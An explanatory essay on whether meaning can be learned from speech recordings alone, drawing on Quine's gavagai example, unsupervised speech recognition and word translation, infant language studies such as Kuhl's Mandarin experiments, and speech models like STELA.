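The philosopher W. V. Quine argued that reference remains uncertain even for a linguist who can see what speakers are talking about. As *Concept Alignment* (2024) retells his example, a speaker of an unknown language points at a rabbit and says "gavagai". The word could mean "rabbit", "undetached rabbit part" or "temporal stage of a rabbit". Wherever there is a rabbit there are also its parts and stages, so pointing can't separate these meanings. Asking "is this the same gavagai as that?" doesn't settle it either, because the linguist could translate "the same" as "part of the same rabbit".

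Quine's ambiguity is mostly harmless for an alien who wants to know what people are talking about. A translator who takes "gavagai" to mean "undetached rabbit part" and adjusts everything else to match will still expect a rabbit. The ambiguity between "fep" and "dax" matters more, because a translator who confuses rain with snow will make false predictions about the weather.

A learner with access to pictures may still attach a word to the wrong part of them, and some of these confusions have consequences. *What Is It That You Don't Understand?* (2026) mentions a computer vision system for which "wolf" had come to mean snow.

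### An archive in an alien language

A thought experiment posted online imagines that astronomers receive a signal containing about as much text in an alien language as was used to train GPT-4. Engineers train a single language model on both English and the alien text. They then give it the beginning of a document that claims to contain accurate English translations, followed by an alien passage, and see what it writes.

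Researchers can't test this idea cleanly with human languages. Large archives of English and Chinese contain bilingual documents and dictionaries, so a model that translates between them may have learned how from those. One commenter suggested using a language invented after the model's training ended, but invented languages have far too little text.

Some commenters were optimistic because mathematics is the same everywhere and any civilisation that can send such a signal probably knows about hydrogen and the other elements. Both archives should describe these, and a translator could work outward from them, even to an apple by way of its molecules and DNA. Others suggested starting from statistics. Codebreakers can solve a simple cipher by comparing the frequencies of its symbols with those of letters in ordinary text, and a program could compare words and their associations in the same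 way. Methods for aligning two human languages without a dictionary already work fairly well for English and French.

Others doubted that meaning can be recovered from sound patterns alone. English and French are related languages whose speakers share a planet and a kind of body, which may make translating between them easier. People needed the Rosetta Stone to read Egyptian hieroglyphs, and nobody has deciphered the Voynich manuscript, a medieval book in an unknown script. One commenter thought it might be possible to swap some words while preserving nearly all the associations between words, in which case patterns alone might not show which word has which meaning. Translations would also be hard to check when nobody speaks both languages, since a model can't reliably explain why it chose one translation over another.

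The optimists' case is strongest for scientific writing, where few interpretations fit the numbers. It is weaker for everyday text, as the original poster recognised by asking whether the method could find the word for "fruit" if neither archive contained advanced science. Hieroglyphs are a less discouraging comparison than they seem, because nobody had a vast archive of them. However, a model trained on both languages need not connect them, since it could predict each one well while keeping them separate.

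Bender and Koller concede that if translation systems trained on two unmatched archives became as accurate as those trained on matched translations, this would seem to contradict their conclusion. The alternative, they suggest, is that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. Either way, translation would let an alien understand our sentences by reading them in its own language.

### The alien with our recordings

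An alien with recordings of human speech is in the same position as the astronomers, except that it has sound instead of text. Its archive is also likely to be smaller, since a thousand radio stations would need almost 12 years to produce a trillion words at the pace of Kamper's audiobooks. Current methods for finding words in sound make so many mistakes that they would obscure much of the structure the alien needs to match.

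Knowing physics would help the alien. Suppose it had worked out the number words and recognised a lecture about the chemical elements from the pattern of numbers in the periodic table. Element 55 is caesium, and physicists define a second as 9,192,631,770 cycles of a particular radiation from caesium atoms. They define a metre as the distance light travels in 1/299,792,458 of a second. The alien could use these definitions to work out how long a metre is. If the archive also said that the steps of a staircase are usually about 18 centimetres high and that people climb them, the alien would know something definite about staircases without having seen one.

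Each step in this chain depends on the one before, so a mistake about the number words would spoil every later step. Nobody has shown that any method can follow such a chain from raw sound. The chain also uses definitions that are rare on the radio, although an archive with many lectures would include them.

A more common source of grounding in radio is the time of day. Announcers often say the time, so an alien with continuous recordings would find that one phrase tends to occur every 12 or 24 hours and another an hour later. From this it could learn the words for the hours in order, but not which hour is "one". Countdowns such as "ten, nine, eight" before a rocket launch would help with that.

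The alien could check some translations even though nobody spoke both languages. For example, it could calculate when eclipses occurred from the orbits of the Earth and the moon. If the recordings were dated and the alien translated one as a report of a total solar eclipse on a day when none occurred, the translation would probably be wrong. This method would not work for most conversation, because people mostly discuss things that an alien could neither calculate nor observe from a distance.

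## Adding pictures, text or another language

A learner that has only the sound patterns of speech may be unable to tell which word means rain and which means snow. It needs some link to the world to learn what words refer to. Researchers have tried adding pictures, text in the same language, or a second language. Pictures show the learner the things that words refer to, while text or a second language can provide that link only if the learner already understands it.

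### Pictures and video

Räsänen reviews models that learn from recordings paired with photographs. One network turns each recording into a list of numbers, and another turns each photograph into a list of the same length. Training makes the lists for a photograph and its spoken caption more alike, and the lists for mismatched pairs less alike. Nobody tells the model where words begin or which word goes with which object.

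A single photograph paired with its spoken caption is ambiguous. If the caption is "a dog on the staircase", the sound "dog" could mean the animal or the steps. But other captions mention a dog in a field or on a beach, and those photographs have the animal in common.

In 2016, David Harwath and colleagues trained such a model on 111,400 spoken captions. When a caption reached a word for something visible, the speech network's output closely matched the image network's. A year later, Grzegorz Chrupała and colleagues used synthetic speech to caption over 300,000 photographs. Their model's estimates of how similar two sentences are in meaning correlated with people's ratings at above 0.6, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

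Picking out the exact photograph is harder. *Linguistic unit discovery from multi-modal inputs in unwritten languages* (Scharenborg, Besacier and colleagues, 2018) used 8,000 photographs with five spoken captions each. Given a caption, the best system ranked the right photograph in its top ten only 10 percent of the time.

These models learn some kinds of words better than others. According to Räsänen, a model trained on English captions relied mostly on nouns, while one trained on Japanese also used "ga", a particle that marks the subject. Another model learned to tell singular from plural nouns but did badly on verbs, probably because a still photograph rarely shows an action clearly. Video should help with verbs, although speech in films often doesn't describe what is on the screen. A model trained on *Peppa Pig* cartoons still learned some word meanings.

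In 2023, Khorrami and colleagues measured what pictures add to learning from sound. A model trained on sound alone learned to distinguish phonemes and some words, but it did not link words to objects. When it then trained with images, it learned words faster and quickly linked them to objects. It kept those links through a later period of training on sound alone. If this holds at larger scales, an alien could learn from a small illustrated collection first and then return to its radio archive without losing what it had learned.

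The collection could be fairly small. Khorrami and Räsänen (2025) used recordings of infants' lives to estimate how often people name the 80 most common objects while the infant can see them. They then gave a model two, four or six months' worth of these events, using photographs of whole scenes and captions of whole sentences. The model learned to match words with objects, and its vocabulary grew roughly as an infant's does. But this worked only if the model had first trained on speech alone, to simulate the first six months of life.

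Photographs with captions are still much tidier than what an infant sees and hears. In 2019, Räsänen and Khorrami trained a model on about 3.5 hours of speech recorded around infants. It showed signs of learning words, but people had labelled what the infant was attending to, so the model never had to recognise an object. Vong and colleagues (2024) used real images from a camera worn on one infant's head, but replaced the sound with transcripts. Their model learned to match many words with what they refer to. In a chapter from March 2026, Räsänen says that no study has yet combined real sound and real images from children's lives at a realistic scale.

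### Writing in the same language

A learner that has recordings and text in the same language, but no transcripts, can still compare patterns in the two. For example, a speech unit that occurs only at the ends of syllables is more likely to be the "ng" of "sing" than an h. One such clue is weak evidence, but the learner can look for the assignment of sounds to symbols that best fits all of them. *Completely Unsupervised Phoneme Recognition by Adversarially Learning Mapping Relationships from Audio Embeddings* (2018) treated this matching as a kind of translation.

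*Unsupervised Speech Recognition* (Baevski, Hsu and colleagues, 2021) made the approach work well. Its system groups the internal states of wav2vec 2.0 into clusters and cuts the recording wherever the cluster changes. A small network then labels each piece with a phoneme. A second network is trained to distinguish these labels from phonemes taken from real text. The first network is trained to make the second misclassify its output as real text, which it can do only if that output has the same patterns as the text.

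On a small benchmark, the system got 11.3 percent of phonemes wrong, compared with 26.1 percent for the best earlier method. On difficult audiobook recordings, it got 5.9 percent of words wrong. That was about as good as the best systems from two years earlier, which had trained on 960 hours of transcribed speech.

The system had some help from people who knew the language. Software converted the text into phonemes, which requires knowing how English spelling works. Baevski and colleagues also chose which layer of wav2vec 2.0 to use by testing every layer on transcribed speech.

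*Unsupervised Speech Recognition at the Syllable Level* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) removed the need for pronunciation software by matching syllables instead of phonemes. When the text came from transcripts of the same recordings, with the pairing removed, the system got 17.5 percent of letters wrong in English, compared with 33.8 percent for Baevski's method when it had to work with letters. In Mandarin, where a written character usually corresponds to one syllable, the new system got 12.2 percent of phones wrong.

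When the text came from other books, the English error rate rose from 17.5 to 33.3 percent. To test the effect of subject matter, Wang and colleagues mixed other kinds of text into the training material of a related system. Its error rate was 33.0 percent without the added text, 42.8 percent when half the text came from Wikipedia and 75.6 percent when half was image captions. *Analyzing the Robustness of Unsupervised Speech Recognition* (Lin, Hsu and colleagues, 2021) had found the same weakness in Baevski's system.

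Yang, Barkoczi and colleagues (2026), in *Sequence-Level Unsupervised Training in Speech Recognition*, worked out when the method can succeed in principle. They prove that two conditions are enough:

1. Each speech unit depends only on the phoneme being spoken, and not on its neighbours.
2. No phoneme has the same frequency at every position in a sentence as another phoneme, or as any weighted mixture of the others.

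Without the second condition, swapping two phonemes could leave the statistics unchanged, as swapping "fep" and "dax" did. English audiobook transcripts meet this condition, though not by a wide margin. Real speech breaks the first condition to some extent, because neighbouring sounds overlap. Yang and colleagues think it holds well enough in practice, since methods that assume it have worked.

All of this requires the language to have a written form, and Scharenborg and colleagues estimate that about half of languages have none. Writing can also leave out sounds, as Hebrew and Arabic scripts do with most vowels.

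Text in the same language doesn't show the learner what any word refers to. Someone who reads English could use the system's transcripts to understand the recordings. An alien who couldn't read English would have a cleaner archive, which should make words and grammar easier to learn, but it still wouldn't know which word means rain.

### Matching two vocabularies by shape

A learner that already understands a second language can get meanings from it. The easiest case is a recording with its translation. Scharenborg and colleagues had about four hours of speech in Mboshi, a Bantu language of Congo-Brazzaville, with a French translation of each utterance. They trained a translation network on these pairs and put a word boundary in the Mboshi wherever the matching French word changed. The network scored 40.8 out of 100 for finding word boundaries, against 19.3 for a method that used only the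 sound.

An alien has no translated recordings, but it has its own language. It could try to match the two vocabularies by comparing the pattern of differences in how words are used within each. Suppose a program has measured how differently people use three English words, and has done the same for three words of an unknown language.

| English words | Distance | Unknown words | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
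| baby, dog | 3 | lum, tav | 9 |
| baby, staircase | 8 | rik, tav | 3 |
| dog, staircase | 9 | lum, rik | 8 |

"Rik" and "tav" are 3 apart, so they must be "baby" and "dog" in some order, which leaves "lum" as "staircase". "Baby" is closer to "staircase" than "dog" is, and "rik" is closer to "lum" than "tav" is, so "rik" is "baby" and "tav" is "dog". But the method is fragile. If the program had measured 8.4 from "lum" to "tav" and 8.6 from "lum" to "rik", the learner would have swapped "baby" and "dog".

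With a large vocabulary, many more distances between words have to match across the two languages. Conneau, Lample and colleagues (2017), in *Word Translation Without Parallel Data*, gave each word in a language a position in a 300-dimensional space, based on the words that occur near it. They then looked for a rotation that would line up one language's words with the other's. Rotation doesn't change the distances between words within a language.

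They found the rotation with a judge much like Baevski's, trained to tell rotated words of one language from words of the other. The program adjusted the rotation until the judge did badly. It then refined the rotation using a provisional dictionary made of pairs of common words that were each other's closest match. On one English-to-Italian test, this method found a correct translation for 66.2 percent of words, compared with 63.7 percent for the best method that started from a real dictionary.

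*On the Limitations of Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction* (Søgaard, Ruder and Vulić, 2018) tests the method on more languages and compares it with a simpler one that uses words spelled the same in both languages as a starting dictionary. The table gives the percentage of English words each method translated correctly.

| From English to | No dictionary | Starting from identical spellings |
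|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 81.9 | 82.6 |
| Polish | 46.8 | 52.6 |
| Hungarian | 45.1 | 46.6 |
| Turkish | 32.7 | 39.2 |
| Finnish | 0.1 | 28.0 |
| Greek | 0.1 | 43.0 |
| Estonian | 0.0 | 31.5 |

The method also scored zero with a Finnish collection of 1.7 billion words, so the failures were not due to a shortage of text. Søgaard and colleagues suspect that grammar caused them. Finnish and Estonian each have more than ten case endings, which spread a word's uses over many forms. The method did work between Finnish and Estonian, which are closely related, with 29.6 percent correct. Luck also mattered, because about one run in ten succeeded for Finnish, Estonian and Greek.

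Matching failed even for English and Spanish when the two collections covered different subjects, such as parliamentary debates and medical documents, or when different algorithms had placed the words. Conneau and colleagues had used Wikipedia, which covers many of the same subjects in both languages. Two years later, Li, Luo and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple and Effective Approach to Robust Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction*, reported that such methods still scored 0 percent on many distant pairs, including English and Japanese. They traced this to the first rough match, which was too poor for the refinement to build on, and proposed a way to improve it.

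All of these experiments used written words. An alien would first have to find the words in the sound, and its language would presumably differ from English far more than Finnish does. The alien would also have no words spelled the same in both languages to start from.

### When translation without a dictionary is possible

*A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2022) examines how much two languages need to have in common. In its first model, a language consists of simple facts about which animal eats which. The learner has three Welsh sentences: "bwytaodd siarc siarc", "bwytaodd eog bennog" and "bwytaodd siarc eog". It also knows, in English, that sharks eat salmon, salmon eat herring, sharks eat sharks and herring eat small crustaceans.

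"Bwytaodd" is in every Welsh sentence, so it probably means "eat". Only "siarc" appears twice in one sentence, so it should be "shark". The shark eats "eog", so "eog" is "salmon" and "bennog" is "herring".

For larger languages of this kind, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, up to a constant factor and with 99 percent probability, the share of sentences that the best-fitting translator gets wrong is at most

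log n / (α²d) + (1/α) × √(r log n / m)

Here n is the number of things the learner's own language describes, r is the number the unknown language describes, and m is the number of sentences heard. The average number of facts about each thing is d. The agreement between the two sets of facts is α, which ranges from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical).

More sentences shrink the second part of the formula but don't change the first, so even an endless archive doesn't guarantee a correct translation if the two sides share too little. Halving the agreement makes the first part four times as large, and making up for that takes four times as many facts about each thing. By this account, a rich language is easier to translate than a simple one.

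Their second model relies on both languages avoiding the same nonsense, such as "I died 3 times tomorrow", and assumes nothing about grammar. Suppose a tenth of all possible sentences are nonsense, and a translator gets half of its sentences wrong. Each translation then has about a 5 percent chance of being nonsense, so the translator has a 0.6 percent chance of producing no nonsense in 100 sentences. But if there are millions of candidate translators, thousands of bad ones will pass this test by luck. The learner therefore needs more sentences when there are more candidates.

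The proofs start from text, and they assume that a correct translator is among the candidates and that the learner can search through all of them, which may be impossible in practice. Goldwasser and colleagues tested the theory only on small artificial languages, and they call the work a first step. The theory usefully separates a lack of recordings from a lack of shared knowledge. An alien could have plenty of recordings and still have too little knowledge in common with us.

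### Do separately trained models end up alike?

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, that neural networks' internal arrangements become more alike as the networks improve, even when one trains on images and another on text. If all good models of the world had much the same internal arrangement, we could match an alien's model to ours by comparing those arrangements.

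In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found strong support for a text-only version of this idea. They used pairs of models that turn a passage into a list of numbers. They collected a million lists from each model, using different passages for the two models in a pair. Their program learned to convert one model's lists into the other's without any matched examples. In a test with 8,192 passages, the converted list was closest to the right passage between 82 and 100 percent of the time.

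However, all the passages came from one collection of English questions and answers. Results on medical records varied widely, and for one pair of models accuracy fell from 84 percent to 1 percent. The program also relied on both models having processed the same language.

The evidence for the broader hypothesis has weakened. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, point out that common similarity measures give unrelated networks a score above zero, and that the score rises with network size. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, which favours networks with more layers. Gröger and colleagues shuffled the data to estimate the scores expected by chance, and most of the overall convergence disappeared once they corrected for them.

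Even image models and text models still agreed about which items are near neighbours, but not about how far apart they are. In the three-word table, neighbours alone would be enough to match the words. The nearest word to "staircase" is "baby", and the nearest to "lum" is "rik". With thousands of words, neighbours would give a matching program less information than distances do. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plato to Aristotle* that studies of convergence disagree largely because they use different standards for calling two models aligned.

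Some of the similarity between models may come from how people build them. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports a similarity of 0.864 between untrained language models and 0.612 after training. Both figures use a measure that Gröger and colleagues found to be inflated, so the first may be partly an artefact. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) found that three of four models grouped words on related topics together, but only one reliably grouped synonyms. This looks more like shared statistics in the training text than a shared picture of the world. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that researchers still disagree about what the models are supposed to converge on.

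An alien's model would have a different design and would have been trained on data from another planet. The studies so far compare models that people built and trained on human data, so they are weak evidence that such a match would work.

### How would anyone know the translation is right?

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, raised this problem in a 2020 blog post about a language model that is fluent in English and Klingon but has never seen a translation between them. The model may well have learned enough to translate, but without a bilingual speaker, nobody can give it correct translations to imitate or judge its translations.

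Researchers who match vocabularies face a mild form of this problem, because using a dictionary to choose the best version of their program would defeat the purpose. Conneau and colleagues instead scored each version by how close the 10,000 most common words lay to their supposed translations. This score tracked the real accuracy, but they could confirm that only because dictionaries existed. It might be less reliable for a language unlike any they tried.

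Another possible check is to translate a sentence into the other language and back. Jha and colleagues trained their program partly on such round trips. A translator that always swaps the words for rain and snow would pass this check, because the second mistake undoes the first.

Plausibility is a better check. Goldwasser and colleagues choose the translator whose output a language model finds most likely. They note that GPT-3 gave "The calf nursed from its mother" more than 1,000 times the probability of the same sentence with "father". A translator that mixed up the two words would score worse on many sentences. But the test would miss plausible mistakes, and it penalizes correct translations of surprising statements. If the archive mentions that male seahorses give birth, a model trained on no text about seahorses would give the wrong translation a higher probability.

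A sounder test is to compare translations with evidence the translator has not used. If the learner had pictures, it could set some aside, translate their captions and check whether the translations fit the pictures. Dated weather reports could work as well as reports of eclipses if the alien had watched the clouds from orbit.

A few such checks may be enough. If an alien knew that "fep" and "dax" meant rain and snow in some order, one recording dated to a snowy day could settle which was which. If the patterns in an archive had narrowed the possible translations to 1,000, ten yes-or-no observations could in principle pick out the right one, if each ruled out half of those remaining. But the alien would need to know the 1,000 candidates, and current methods usually produce a single answer without listing the alternatives that fit nearly as well.

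## What human infants have besides sound

Infants learn a language without a dictionary, a grammar book or lessons. This proves that sound is enough only if an archive could supply as much speech as infants need, if infants learn from sound alone, and if a machine or an alien could learn the same things from it.

### The first year

Infants start learning language early, and Dupoux sets out a timetable of their progress, citing the study behind each step. In 1988, Jacques Mehler and colleagues found that newborns in France could tell French from Russian. Denise Mandel and colleagues reported in 1995 that infants recognise their own names at four and a half months.

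Infants gradually get worse at telling apart many foreign speech sounds. In 1984, Janet Werker and Richard Tees tested English-learning infants on pairs of consonants that English-speaking adults confuse, taken from Hindi and from Nthlakampx, a language of British Columbia. Most infants could tell the consonants apart at six to eight months, but few could at ten to twelve months. However, according to *Perceptual Improvement of Lexical Tones in Infants*, English-learning infants were better at distinguishing two Mandarin tones at ten to twelve months than at six to eight.

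Infants begin to pick words out of continuous speech at about seven and a half months. Peter Jusczyk and Richard Aslin showed this in 1995 by playing infants words such as "cup" and "dog" repeatedly, followed by passages of ordinary speech. Infants of that age listened longer to passages that contained those words, but six-month-olds did not. Some understanding of words comes earlier. In 2012, Elika Bergelson and Daniel Swingley found that infants of six to nine months tended to look at the right picture when a parent named a common food or body part.

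Infants therefore start to learn what words mean before they have finished tuning in to their language's consonants. An infant who connects a word with an object has a clue to that word's sounds and boundaries that recordings do not provide. This may help infants with the bootstrapping problem, so the timetable does not reflect learning from sound alone.

### Hours of speech

Children learning American English hear an estimated 300 to 1,000 hours of speech a year, according to *BabySLM* (Lavechin, Sy and colleagues, 2023). At the top of this range, a child has heard about 3,000 hours by age three, which one radio station could broadcast in about four months.

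Raviv, Tsyhanov and colleagues (2026), in *The Richness of Experience*, measured the amount more directly by recording eight infants at home for 12 to 14 hours a day, most of them for more than two and a half years. They found between 1,900 and 6,600 hours per child in which someone was talking near the infant. These hours include many pauses and contain 6 to 27 million words. At the pace of Kamper's audiobooks, those words would fill about 600 to 2,800 hours of continuous speech, which fits the earlier estimates fairly well.

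An archive could easily supply this much speech. Many children need much less than others. Dupoux reports that the amount children hear can vary more than tenfold, yet they all begin to babble in syllables between about six and ten months. The amount affects the size of their vocabulary, though.

### Five hours of Mandarin

Kuhl, Tsao and Liu (2003), in *Foreign-language experience in infancy*, tested whether infants can learn foreign sounds from recordings. First, 32 infants from English-speaking homes in the United States had 12 sessions of 25 minutes over four weeks, starting at nine months old. For half, native Mandarin speakers read children's books aloud and played with toys. The other half had similar sessions in English. Four speakers took turns with each group. They made frequent eye contact, used the infants' names and spoke in the high, exaggerated style that adults use with babies.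 The Mandarin group heard an average of 33,120 syllables.

The researchers then tested two Mandarin syllables that English speakers find hard to tell apart, roughly "chee" and "shee". The synthetic versions differed only in how long the opening noise took to reach its loudest point, 30 milliseconds in one and 100 in the other. A loudspeaker repeated one syllable, and infants learned that a mechanical toy would start moving when the sound changed. The score averaged how often they turned toward the toy when the sound changed and how often they did not turn when it stayed the same, so guessing would give 50 percent.

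The ten infants who completed the Mandarin sessions and the test scored 65.7 percent, compared with 56.7 percent for the 11 in the English group. The two groups were equally good at telling the English "ra" from "la". The Mandarin group did about as well as infants in Taiwan who had heard Mandarin all their lives, and those tested up to 12 days after their last session did no worse than those tested sooner.

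In the second experiment, another 32 infants heard Mandarin from DVDs of the same speakers using the same books and toys. Half got both picture and sound, and the rest got only sound. The 28 who finished heard an average of 49,866 Mandarin syllables, more than the first group had. Neither half did reliably better than the infants who had heard only English.

The groups were small, but the result still counts against the idea that infants learn sounds simply by hearing them. It is weaker evidence about what recordings contain, because the DVDs included both syllables, in the voices of the same four people, and the infants heard them more often than the live group had. Schatz and colleagues found that a clustering program needed only an hour of speech to show the difference between English and Japanese listeners on r and l. Inattention, which doesn't affect a program, may explain much of the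 infants' failure to learn from recordings. Observers rated the infants' attention from 1 to 5, and the averages were 3.53 for live Mandarin, 2.79 for video and 1.48 for sound alone, although the last group had nothing to watch.

A live speaker's gaze might also provide information. Kuhl and colleagues point out that the speakers often looked at the toy or picture they were talking about and that the infants followed their gaze, which may have helped them pick out the words. In support of this, Conboy et al. (2015) found that infants' eye movements during play sessions with Spanish-speaking tutors predicted how well they learned Spanish sounds.

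Other results suggest that company helps mainly by keeping infants alert. UConn Today's *Infants Are More Likely to Learn When With a Peer* (2018) describes a later study in which infants who watched language videos with another infant showed signs of more mature learning than those who watched alone, although the other infant could not teach them Mandarin. Passive listening can also work for some kinds of sound. *Plasticity after perceptual narrowing for voice perception* cites a study in which 12-month-olds regained their sensitivity to foreign musical rhythms from a CD played at home while their parents went about their usual routines.

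The infants' age may have mattered too. Experiments suggest that infants' ability to learn from how often different sounds occur is weakening by ten months, according to *Theta brain rhythms index perceptual narrowing in infant speech perception*. Younger infants might have learned something from the DVDs, and so might infants given hundreds of hours of recordings.

### A child who heard English from television

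It would be unethical to raise a child on recordings, but some children have come close by accident. In 1981, Jacqueline Sachs, Barbara Bard and Marie Johnson described two hearing brothers whose parents were deaf. The older boy, whom they called Jim, had heard English mainly from television and had spent little time with people who spoke it. At three years and nine months, he could talk, but his pronunciation was poor and he combined words in odd ways, such as "I want that make". After an adult began visiting regularly to talk with him, his speech improved within months.

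A single child who learned normal English from television would show that it is possible, but Jim's difficulties don't show that it is impossible, since something else about his early life may have held him back. He had also met some English speakers, so researchers can't credit television with everything he did learn. His rapid progress could mean that television had already taught him a great deal, or that a three-year-old learns quickly from conversation regardless of what he has heard before.

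Jim's case fits the research Kuhl and colleagues cite, which found that older children learn particular words from television but not sounds or grammar. Television has pictures, so Jim had more kinds of information than a learner given only recordings, although he heard far less speech than a large archive contains.

### Before birth and in conversation

Infants begin to hear in the last three months of pregnancy, when the mother's body muffles speech but lets through some of its rhythm and melody. This may be why newborns prefer their mother's voice and can tell apart languages with different rhythms. Cruz Blandón, Gonzalez-Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating prenatal language exposure in computational models*, filtered speech to imitate this muffling and trained models on it before giving them normal speech. Räsänen reports that this substantially changed the course of learning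 but did not make the models more like infants overall. Machines can have this early exposure too, because engineers can muffle recordings in the same way.

Infants also have a voice, and caregivers who respond to it. *Learning to Pronounce First Words in Three Languages* (Howard and Messum, 2014) describes a simulated infant called Elija that discovered by itself how to make sounds with a model vocal tract. Speakers of English, French and German played the caregiver and responded to Elija's sounds when it felt natural, usually with the nearest well-formed sound of their own language. Elija linked each of its movements to the reply, and the caregivers could then teach it to say simple words.

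These replies solve part of the problem of learning phonemes. If a baby makes several slightly different sounds and a parent answers them all with the same syllable, the baby has evidence that they count as one sound in that language. Recordings may include parents answering babies, but a learner that only listens cannot try out a sound it is unsure about. Caregivers also adjust their speech to what a child already understands, but none of the models Räsänen reviews can influence its next input.

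Replies to babbling differ from correction. Infants learn a good deal before they can talk, when parents have little to correct. These replies also can't explain what infants learn in the months before they babble.

Infants can also see what people are talking about, which lets them link words to objects as the models trained on pictures do. Blind children learn to speak too, but they can touch the things that people name. *Third Party Social Interaction and Word Learning from Video* suggests that a child can learn a word without taking part in the conversation. In that study, 64 toddlers saw someone name an object, either live or on video. They were more likely to learn the word when she was talking to another adult than when she was talking to them. The toddlers still saw the object, so this is not evidence that they could have learned the word from sound alone.

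### Languages that suit children

Infants also benefit from learning a language that earlier infants managed to learn. In 2008, Morten Christiansen and Nick Chater argued that languages have adapted to the human brain much more than the brain has adapted to language. Children are less likely to pass on a construction they find hard to learn or remember, and languages change far faster than genes. Over many generations, the patterns that survive tend to be the ones children guess correctly from little evidence. Christiansen and Chater attribute these guesses to general features of human memory, perception and thought, without assuming an innate grammar. Kuhl and colleagues also suggest that the features that help children learn may have shaped language itself.

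Simon Kirby, Hannah Cornish and Kenny Smith observed a similar process in a 2008 experiment. They taught a volunteer random invented words for moving coloured shapes, then used that volunteer's answers, including the mistakes, to teach the next one. By the tenth volunteer, the invented languages were more regular and easier to learn. The volunteers were adults who already spoke a language, so the experiment shows that learners can reshape a language, but not that infants did.

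If Christiansen and Chater are right, we can infer less from a child's success about what an alien could do. Suppose human learners tend to treat phrases as units. Rules that move or match whole phrases would then be more likely to survive, and a child who heard only ambiguous questions would be inclined to guess the hierarchical rule. An alien with different habits might need many more examples to reach the same rule. But an archive could provide more, and some limits, such as finite memory, probably apply to any learner.

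### Models with a child's share of speech

Researchers can use computer models to test what a learner with no body or company could learn from as much speech as an infant hears. *Simulating Early Phonetic and Word Learning Without Linguistic Categories* describes STELA, the model in the simulation that used up to 3,200 hours of speech. Marvin Lavechin and colleagues trained it separately on English and French audiobooks.

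Räsänen reports that STELA got 75 percent of ABX comparisons right in its own language after 50 hours of speech and more than 81 percent after 3,200. It was always better at the sounds of the language it had heard, as older infants are. When it had to tell real words from invented ones, it scored almost 63 percent after 3,200 hours, about as well as a learner that knew a quarter of the words and guessed the rest. Three-year-olds, by comparison, know many words and can hold simple conversations.

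The researchers conclude that learners may not need phoneme or word categories at the start and that these may emerge at the end of learning. The results for sounds support this, but the word score is too low to show that the same process can produce a child's vocabulary.

STELA also got better at foreign sounds as it heard more speech, whereas infants get worse at many of them. The comparison is imperfect because STELA was tested on all the contrasts in the other language, while infant studies usually pick contrasts that are missing from the infant's language. People also generally do worse in a second language the later they start it, but Koga, Kando and Miyao (2025), in *Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Exhibit the Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition?*, found that HuBERT models that began English after more training on Japanese or French did as well or better. Exposure to speech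 alone may not explain why late starters do worse, and the maturing of the brain may play a part.

Audiobooks are much cleaner than the speech infants hear, in which background noise can be as loud as the voices. In 2024, Lavechin and colleagues trained STELA on recordings from devices children wore at home, and its advantage in the language it was trained on disappeared. Part of the advantage returned when the researchers helped the model separate speech from other sounds and tell speakers apart, and artificially varied its training speech.

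BabySLM tests such models on language that children encounter. Earlier tests included words like "zirconium", which toddlers rarely hear. BabySLM's word test contrasts real words such as "cookie" with made-up ones such as "kootie". Its grammar test uses short pairs such as "The good mom" and "The mom good", or "The dad cuts himself" and "The dad cuts herself". All the models in the table use the same older kind of language model.

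| Training material | Hours | Words (%) | Grammar (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound from recorders that children wore | 1,024 | 49.5 | 50.3 |
| Sound from parents and children at home | 128 | 56.8 | 50.3 |
| The same 128 hours as phonemes | 128 | 75.4 | 55.1 |
| The same 128 hours as written words | 128 | not tested | 65.1 |

The model trained on the most realistic recordings did no better than guessing. A model trained on 1,024 hours of audiobooks did much better on words but scored only 52.8 percent on grammar. Lavechin and colleagues point out that the test used clear synthetic speech, which sounds very unlike distant voices in a noisy house. Infants who have learned at home cope with clear speech in a laboratory, so a model of infants should too.

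These failures may be due more to the models than to the recordings. STELA's language model dates from 2021 and predates the better speech units in GSLM2. Few researchers have tried newer methods on such recordings. *BabAR* (2026) identifies only two self-supervised models trained on daylong recordings from children's surroundings.

Raviv and colleagues obtained much better results. They trained a separate model for each of eight infants, using the speech from that child's home in the order the child had heard it. On average, the models learned 37.5 of 39 English phonemes, and several learned thousands of words. Each model's vocabulary growth matched the child's with an average error of 22 days.

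However, the models learned from synthetic speech. Software transcribed the home recordings, and a speech synthesiser read the transcripts aloud in eight clear female voices, which removed the noise and most of the variation that STELA had failed to handle. The researchers also set each model's learning speed from the corresponding child's progress, so the close match in timing is weak evidence. They counted a phoneme as learned if at least 30 percent of its occurrences fell in units that mostly represented that phoneme. They counted a word as learned if the model had confidently predicted its sounds at least 15 times, which doesn't require knowing what the word means.

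The models also needed far more repetition than children seem to get. Each day they had to process about 25 to 30 times as much speech as the child heard, most of it replayed from earlier days. Raviv and colleagues compare this to the way the brain replays memories during sleep. When they cut one model's daily speech to 30 percent, it learned only 80 of 649 common early words by the simulated age of two. With 10 percent it learned none, although children who hear very little speech still learn to talk.

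## Built-in assumptions in speech models and in an alien listener

The simulated infants that Raviv and colleagues trained did well partly because software had already cleaned up the speech used to train them. Most speech models get similar help, including those that engineers call unsupervised. Even when a model trains without transcripts, people choose the recordings, the way of measuring sound and the settings. Some of these choices build in facts about human ears or human speech that an alien would not know.

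### What engineers supply

Before training two of the models in *DiscoPhon*, Poli and colleagues used software to find the speech in each recording and cut it into pieces of at most 30 seconds. For HuBERT, they then described each slice of sound on the mel scale, which psychologists built from people's judgements of how far apart two pitches are. By the usual formula, the range from 100 to 200 Hz takes up almost seven times as much of this scale as the range from 5,000 to 5,100 Hz.

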